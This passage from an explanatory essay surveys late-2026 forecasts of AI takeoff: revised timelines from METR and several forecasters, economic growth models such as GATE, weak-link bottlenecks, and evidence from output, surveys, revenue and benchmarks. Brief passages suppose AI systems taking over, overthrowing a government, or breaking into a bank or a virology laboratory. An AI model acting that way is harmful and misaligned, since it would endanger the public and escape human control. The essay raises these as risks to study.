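| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
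| Extending the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |

Less than three months earlier, Lifland's median had been about 2030. The dates in the table span about a year and a half, much less than the change in his median.

The February date deserves the least weight. Few of the model's runs had come close to a speed-up of 1.7, so keeping only those that did leaves an unusual set in which automation tends to be more advanced already. If METR's estimate was somewhat too high, the method selects the wrong runs. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later. They looked for the mistake in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

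The research-taste method needs weaker assumptions. It uses the recent pace of progress regardless of how much of it AI caused, so it doesn't need METR's 80 percent guess, and it assumes no further acceleration. But it assumes that Anthropic's recent pace continues and that research taste improves along with scores on easily graded tasks. METR's estimate of the change in pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmarks, according to 凤凰网. Near the bottom of that range, there would be little reason to revise the earlier dates.

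The new estimate of uplift is also hard to reconcile with the August grading, which found research uplift far behind *AI 2027*. AI's usefulness probably didn't go from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it in three months, so either the earlier estimates were much too low or the new one is too high.

### Christiano and other forecasters

Paul Christiano, the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, also became more worried about a rapid one. He had once expected very powerful AI much later, and in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave it a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. In November 2026, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave three public lectures. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in those two months he had raised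 his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50 percent to about two thirds, though he considered the data weak.

Christiano gave progress in mathematics as one of his reasons. He said that AI had achieved more in mathematics in October than the field had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He thinks machine learning is messier and more limited by computing power than mathematics, but attracts more investment, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He also cited a test built from freelance jobs that take about 10 hours. In a year, the share that AI completed acceptably had risen from under 2 percent to around 40 percent.

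Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say much faster gains are likely within a year or two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view that, without any slowdown, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

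Christiano's estimates of the danger are harder to compare. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. In November he said the chance of an AI takeover would be like a coin toss if companies built AI as fast as they could. He expects them to go slower, so that estimate doesn't replace the 15 percent. He also said any such number is a subjective opinion and he had no mathematical model behind it.

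Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt had both started revising their forecasts before METR's report, because coding agents had done better than they expected. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt had given about a 6 percent chance that Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 would come true. He later put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30 percent. That is far below what the AI Futures Project forecast in November, but he made the estimate months before METR's report, so it doesn't show how he would weigh the new evidence.

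Zvi Mowshowitz worries that some forecasters have begun to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under". He notes that when progress is exponential, a small error in estimating its acceleration can shift the predicted date a lot.

His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is smaller than it sounds, because he would be surprised if companies pressed ahead and still had nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2028. He wants plans that would work whether the critical events happen in 2027 or later.

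## Would acceleration come from automating AI research or the whole economy?

In the AI Futures Project's forecasts, takeoff starts inside a few AI companies, where AI learns to do AI research, and the rest of the economy changes afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how a century of technological progress might happen in a few years if AI can speed up research in general.

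In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to spread through ordinary jobs before it automates AI research. Economic growth would then fund more chips, and AI would keep improving mainly because there was more computing power to train and run it.

### How much does research matter?

American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022, and Erdil and Barnett attribute about a fifth of that growth to research. Official statistics attribute 0.2 percentage points to research by private companies, and Erdil and Barnett add about the same for public research. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research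 labour, so most of the revenue from an AI that could do any job would come from outside research.

These numbers are a good guide to where AI companies will find customers but a weaker guide to takeoff. They measure what research contributed while the number of researchers grew slowly, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply that number within a few years.

AI research might also be an exception, since it improves the researchers. Erdil and Barnett accept that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers, but it also needs experiments, which take computing power. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were like that, and labour and computing power started out equally important, unlimited researchers with the same computing power could raise total research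 effort only about fivefold. Such a limit exists only when the elasticity is below 1, and Whitfill and Wu's later estimates for AI companies fell on both sides of 1, so the manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI research.

Their other argument is that AI can't take over research without being able to do most other jobs too. They went through 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six, and for only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. This is convincing for medicine. But AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, and their employers can record everything they do, so the argument may be weakest for AI research.

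Someone can accept this picture and still expect AI to transform the economy soon. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett expected the transformation in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 to 35 or more. The picture also allows for fast growth once the change comes. According to the description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Patel's 2025 interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the two found an intelligence explosion implausible but were convinced that the economy would eventually double every year or two. They had also founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work, so they had a financial stake in broad automation.

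### How GATE turns automation into growth

Epoch AI's model *GATE* shows how broad automation could speed up growth without a software intelligence explosion. Each year, the simulated economy invests part of its output in chips, data centres and research on hardware and software, which raises effective compute. More effective compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more for running AI adds "digital workers" to the tasks it can already do. Output rises, and the economy invests some of the increase in more AI.

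In the model, growth can explode because a country can add digital workers by buying more chips. Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, describes this as turning labour into something an economy can accumulate. Investment can't add human workers in the same way, so if a country doubles its machines but has the same number of people, output less than doubles, and each further round of investment adds less.

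Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the economy can grow by more than 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Explosive growth, which they define as more than 30 percent a year, requires 50 to 70 percent automation. They then add three factors that slow growth: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers who never find other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak.

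The model's weakest assumption is that a single planner sets investment to make people as well off as possible over the long run. In the default version, the planner also knows in advance what the spending will achieve. The planner chose to invest $25 trillion in 2025, about a quarter of world output. The five largest cloud-computing companies spent roughly $380 billion on all capital projects that year, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. Adding doubtful investors and the other limit on developers' returns lowers the planner's figure only to about 15 percent of world output. Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main reason for the gap, and they consider the model's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

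This makes the dates useless as forecasts. It also casts some doubt on the 20 percent figure, because an economy that bought far fewer chips would have far fewer digital workers on the tasks AI could do. The general result, that growth can speed up long before AI does everything, is better supported because it still held when factors that slow growth were included.

GATE can't show which of the two views is right, though, because its assumptions practically rule out a software intelligence explosion. Software in the model can't improve by several orders of magnitude in a year unless the whole economy grows by something like 1,000 percent. The model also assumes that AI automates a fixed list of tasks as effective compute grows, with no separate obstacle for physical work that needs robots.

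### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, improving chips, or making more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) considers what happens as AI takes over each kind of work in turn. Each row of the table includes the feedback loops in the rows above it.

| Loop added | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for growth in effective compute |
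|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Months to train a model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | Many months to make the new chips | 75% | 18 orders |
| Chip production | Mining, building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 90% | 23 orders |

The percentages are rough judgements that leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles, but the argument for why they rise is fairly strong. In the past, each doubling of the effort put into chip research went with about five doublings of the computation a dollar could buy, well above the one doubling that acceleration requires. In chip production, doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more. That alone gives steady exponential growth, and any improvement in the robots makes it faster, unless raw materials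 become much harder to get.

So if the returns to software research turn out to be below 1, takeoff might only be delayed. Davidson and colleagues describe a "gradual" scenario in which AI progress starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and accelerates only as AI and robots take over the chip industry. In their "bumpy" scenario, software improves a thousandfold very quickly, then stalls until the hardware loops start. They also think a much larger software explosion is plausible, in which AI invents ways to build factories faster and the later loops start without a pause.

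The gradual scenario is close to what Erdil and Barnett expect. It would also be easier to notice, because the chip production loop needs mines, power stations and factories in many countries, while a software explosion could happen in one company's existing data centres.

### A little automation everywhere else

In May 2026 Tom Davidson and several co-authors published a simulation that covers automation of both AI research and the wider economy. In the simulation, explosive growth followed within six years if AI automated all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

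The result comes from feedback between sectors. Better software makes research on chips and other technology more productive, better chips run more AI researchers, and the extra output pays for more research of every kind. To see why 5 percent might be enough, suppose (with invented numbers) that each round of software progress supplies 90 percent of the extra research effort that the next round needs. Software progress would slow down on its own, but it would accelerate if gains from better chips and higher output supplied another 15 percent.

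A little automation elsewhere therefore matters most when software research is already close to sustaining itself. The "5 percent" figure can be misleading because the simulation also requires AI to do all software research, and agents in 2026 were still bad at choosing and judging ideas.

### The tasks that stay slow

Partial automation achieves much less if the remaining tasks hold everything else back. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". Suppose AI does a set of tasks that now makes up a share *s* of the economy, and does them so well that their output is unlimited. If nothing else changes:

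new output ÷ old output = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, while GATE's default setting implies about 0.61. This seemingly small difference has enormous effects when AI has automated nearly all tasks.

| Tasks with unlimited output | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
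| All work done by thinking (a third) | 1.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times | 100 times |

These figures assume that nobody moves to the remaining tasks. In reality, displaced workers would, and that would raise output further, possibly by a lot in the last row.

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. When they fitted it to data on American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they let machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry had, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in that version becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. That version also starts from 4.2 percent growth, about double the real rate.

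The historical evidence behind these runs is shaky because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT when each task became automated. They estimate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each performs, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's answers indicate. They label the paper preliminary.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects mainly to the speed of automation in Jones and Tonetti's scenarios. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest of those scenarios the post discusses, because he thinks AI will take over the remaining tasks sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Both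 the speed of automation and bottlenecks matter, and if AI differs from earlier machines, we can't determine from the past how fast it will automate tasks.

A more basic problem with using this model to judge takeoff is that research in it uses the same mix of goods as the rest of the economy, so AI can't automate research ahead of everything else. Slow growth in the model is evidence about how long the economy might take to change, but it is little evidence about whether AI could become superhuman first. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones himself warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the dangers forward. An AI that was superhuman only at software could do great damage by breaking into a bank or a virology laboratory, even if it added little to economic output.

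### Which came first?

If AI research is automated first, AI companies should speed up while most people's jobs change little. Erdil and Barnett instead expected waves of automation to displace workers on a large scale and change public opinion before AI did much to accelerate science. They also expected AI progress to come mainly from more computing power.

By late 2026, it looked more likely that acceleration would come from automating AI research before the wider economy. METR's best guess was that AI, rather than faster growth in training compute, had caused most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. There had been no comparable wave of job losses. But a doubling at one company is far from an explosion, and AI hadn't taken over the research. In October, Epoch AI said that AI could "not yet" automate it.

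Some of the evidence fits weak links better than either picture, such as the small rise in software releases among programmers using AI agents.

Broad automation also remains a plausible source of acceleration in later stages, because the laboratories sped up while their supply of chips was growing. Windfall Trust describes a paper that projects capital spending of $1.09 trillion by the five largest cloud companies in 2027, about 19 percent of all private fixed investment in the United States. Investors are paying for this largely in advance. If AI doesn't earn enough from ordinary work to justify the spending, chips for AI research may arrive more slowly.

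By autumn 2026 Erdil himself had moved partway toward the other view, with his 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

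## Does AI progress from 2023 to 2026 already count as a slow takeoff?

By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, while the wider economy had hardly changed. Some people call this the early part of a slow takeoff and others say takeoff hasn't started, often because they measure different things.

Takeoff begins when AI reaches roughly human level, but that definition is hard to apply to models with uneven abilities. The models of 2026 could solve famous problems in mathematics but couldn't do a video editor's job, whereas people once pictured a machine reaching human level at everything at about the same time. People who say takeoff has begun usually argue that these models already do things that once seemed to require AGI, and that they make programmers and mathematicians more productive. People who disagree tend to point to economic output. Tom Davidson starts takeoff at AI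 that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks. His definition suits uneven systems better, but nobody has a good measurement of what share AI could automate.

### World output

By Paul Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. According to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026), the world economy grew by 3.5 percent in 2025, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. If those forecasts are right, output will grow by about 10 percent over the three years and would have to grow by another 81 percent in 2028 to double in four years.

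By this test, no takeoff has begun. The test also can't yet show whether a future takeoff will be slow or fast, because that depends on which doubling comes first.

A world average could hide a takeoff in a few countries. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reports that 32 countries now account for 95 percent of global growth, down from 54 in April. But the United States and China, which account for more than three quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment, aren't growing unusually fast. The IMF expects them to grow by 2.3 percent and 4.5 percent, respectively, in 2026.

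AI already affects these figures, mainly through the money companies spend building it. The IMF raised its 2026 forecast slightly from July, largely because of investment in AI infrastructure. The United States gains less from this than its spending suggests, because it imports much of the equipment and GDP counts only domestic production. A war in the Middle East has also pushed up oil prices and slowed growth, so the fall from 3.5 to 3.1 percent isn't evidence that AI has no effect. But the war would have to have cut growth by about 16 percentage points to explain why output isn't on course to double in four years.

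Output may also respond late. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, points out that less productive sectors tend to become a larger share of the economy over time. Governments run or subsidise many of them, and he doubts they will adopt AI quickly or use it well. If he is right, AI could far surpass people at research while output still grew at an ordinary pace. The output test would then be a good measure of how much AI had changed daily life, but it would not reliably show when superintelligence had arrived.

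Economists also argue about much smaller changes than the test requires. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026) reports a Stanford AI expert's claim, made in February 2026, that a "productivity liftoff" had begun after productivity growth doubled in 2025. The expert's argument relies on a "J-curve", in which a new technology first absorbs a lot of investment and only later raises productivity. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, joked that AI was everywhere except in the macroeconomic data. Even if the Stanford expert is right, twice the usual rate of American productivity growth is still less than 4 percent a year.

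### What companies report

Surveys of companies can show effects that are too small to see in national statistics. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their company over the previous three years.

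The executives expected more from the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Yotzov and colleagues found that employees instead expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives' output forecast amounts to about a quarter of a percent a year, so they weren't expecting a takeoff either.

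The survey's one large weakness is that it predates Claude Opus 4.6 and the other models that led many forecasters to bring their dates forward. The researchers collected the answers between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. But in a later paper, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) reported similar results from a survey of 734 executives. They described AI adoption in May as widespread but shallow, with most companies mainly buying subscriptions. They also found a "productivity paradox" like those of earlier technologies, probably, they thought, because revenue takes time to arrive.

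Part of the delay may come from how companies organise work. A Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026) compares AI with the spread of computers and the internet in the 1990s. The industries that gained most then had invested most in redesigning their work, and they often weren't the first to adopt the technology or the biggest spenders on hardware. Goldman found that investment in AI hardware is rising faster than computer investment did at the same stage. Investment in reorganising work seems to be rising more slowly, although some of it may be missing from official statistics.

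The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, expects large effects to build up gradually, and called AI's impact on employment "a slow moving tsunami". She said the IMF estimates that AI will eventually improve, worsen or eliminate about 40 percent of jobs worldwide, though this estimate gives little indication of when.

### Revenue and investment

AI revenue has grown fast enough to look like a takeoff. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue was growing about fourfold a year at the end of 2025. Capital spending by the five largest cloud companies is projected to grow by 69 percent a year from 2025 to 2027.

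The revenue figures come mostly from company statements and press reports, not audited accounts. Companies often calculate "annual" revenue by multiplying a recent month's sales by twelve, which overstates what they earned over the past year if sales are rising. The total also depends on whether the same company owns the model and the product that uses it. If a software company pays Anthropic to use Claude and then charges its own customers, both payments count as revenue, while a company that uses its own model internally may record none. These problems make the level of revenue uncertain, but they could hardly make ordinary growth look fourfold.

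Investment is weaker evidence that takeoff has begun, because companies are paying for what they expect AI to do later. The IMF assumes in its forecasts that the boom in AI demand will moderate, and lists a reassessment of AI's profitability among the main risks to growth. On the day it published the forecasts, a sell-off in AI-related shares sent South Korea's main stock index down 5.5 percent.

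Revenue clearly does drive one feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues point out that better models earn an AI company more money, which buys chips and data for still better models. This can speed up AI progress even if GDP hardly moves. But many successful companies reinvest revenue in better products, so the loop alone doesn't distinguish a takeoff from a booming industry.

### Faster progress on benchmarks

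AI itself has been improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

In a later analysis of data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The speed-up looks larger than 90 percent here partly because the two analyses start at different dates and divide the models differently.

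The new trend has been close to linear. Epoch AI's fitted line gives a score of 162.0 for 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. This steadiness was part of Naam's argument that no intelligence explosion was visible. If takeoff means that progress keeps getting faster, one speed-up followed by two years at the new pace doesn't qualify.

But progress can be fast even when this index rises in a straight line. If each point takes about 15 percent more effective compute, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a gain of 14 points a year means effective compute grows roughly sevenfold each year. A point also doesn't stand for a fixed amount of improvement. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. The same number of points could matter far more at the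 top of the scale than at the bottom.

Epoch AI also tested whether a curve that keeps getting steeper would fit better. It fitted several curves to data from earlier models and checked how well each predicted later ones. On the three measures where progress had sped up, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions overall. Several steepening curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the data can't rule out continuing acceleration.

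The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained them for such conditions. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be narrower than the index implies, although WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

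### Is AI causing its own progress?

AI doing AI research probably contributed little to the acceleration of 2024. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that the acceleration began at least 18 months before coding tools were good enough to help researchers much. Popst and Toby Ord both think the gains came from new training methods that would soon become expensive to scale up. If they are right, the 2024 acceleration was temporary, even if a different one followed.

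The best evidence that a takeoff has begun comes from Anthropic, where METR thought AI was the main cause of the company's doubled pace by October 2026. But this is only one company, and Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback was probably not yet self-sustaining.

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether it counts as takeoff, because they define the word differently. Takeoff had probably started at Anthropic by late 2026 if it begins when AI first causes a large part of its own progress, but the evidence so far suggests it has not started if that progress must also be able to sustain itself.

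The research and output tests could also keep giving different results for years. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and code, but not at most of the work people pay for. The feedback depends only on the first group of skills. More computing power might be enough for AI to surpass people at those skills, while a lack of good data limited it elsewhere. AI companies would then go through a takeoff that had little effect on the wider economy.

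### Why a slow start could have a fast ending

Slow takeoff, as Christiano described it, eventually becomes fast. In both his test and Davidson's forecast, the last stage is the fastest.

Current revenue trends show how little warning there might be in economic data. The table starts from $30 billion in AI revenue and a world economy of $100 trillion at the end of 2025. It assumes that AI revenue keeps quadrupling every year, that all of it is new output, and that the rest of the economy grows by 3 percent a year.

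| Year | AI revenue at the end of the year | Growth in world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $120 billion | 3.1% |
| 2027 | $480 billion | 3.3% |
| 2028 | $1.9 trillion | 4.3% |
| 2029 | $7.7 trillion | 8.1% |
| 2030 | $31 trillion | 22% |
| 2031 | $123 trillion | 65% |

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, since revenue growth would almost certainly slow before AI companies earned more than everyone else combined. AI's growth rate is constant in the table, but output growth stays below 5 percent until 2029. The first one-year doubling would begin around the middle of 2031. Output would have grown by only about 67 percent in the four years before that, so this would count as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test. If AI revenue tripled each year instead, output would more than double in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as slow.

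Short timelines make a fast takeoff more likely. If superintelligence arrived in 2028 and quickly doubled world output, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first. Someone who expects this is predicting what Christiano would have called a fast takeoff, even if they say a slow one is already under way.

Benchmark trends give no more warning than output does. Epoch AI's trend line for models without reasoning training, extended to June 2026, gives a best score of about 144, which is 18 points below the actual best. A new training method changed the slope within months, and automated research could change it again.

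There are also reasons to expect the last stretch to be slower than this arithmetic suggests. Besides the limits on chips and on how many researchers can usefully work at once, *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points to investment. Much of AI's recent growth has come from rapidly rising spending, which is harder to sustain once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. The inputs to AI might therefore be growing more slowly when the most powerful systems arrive than they did between 2023 and 2026. The essay doesn't consider any one of these constraints enough to guarantee a slow takeoff, but each means that AI must cause more of the progress itself for takeoff to be fast.
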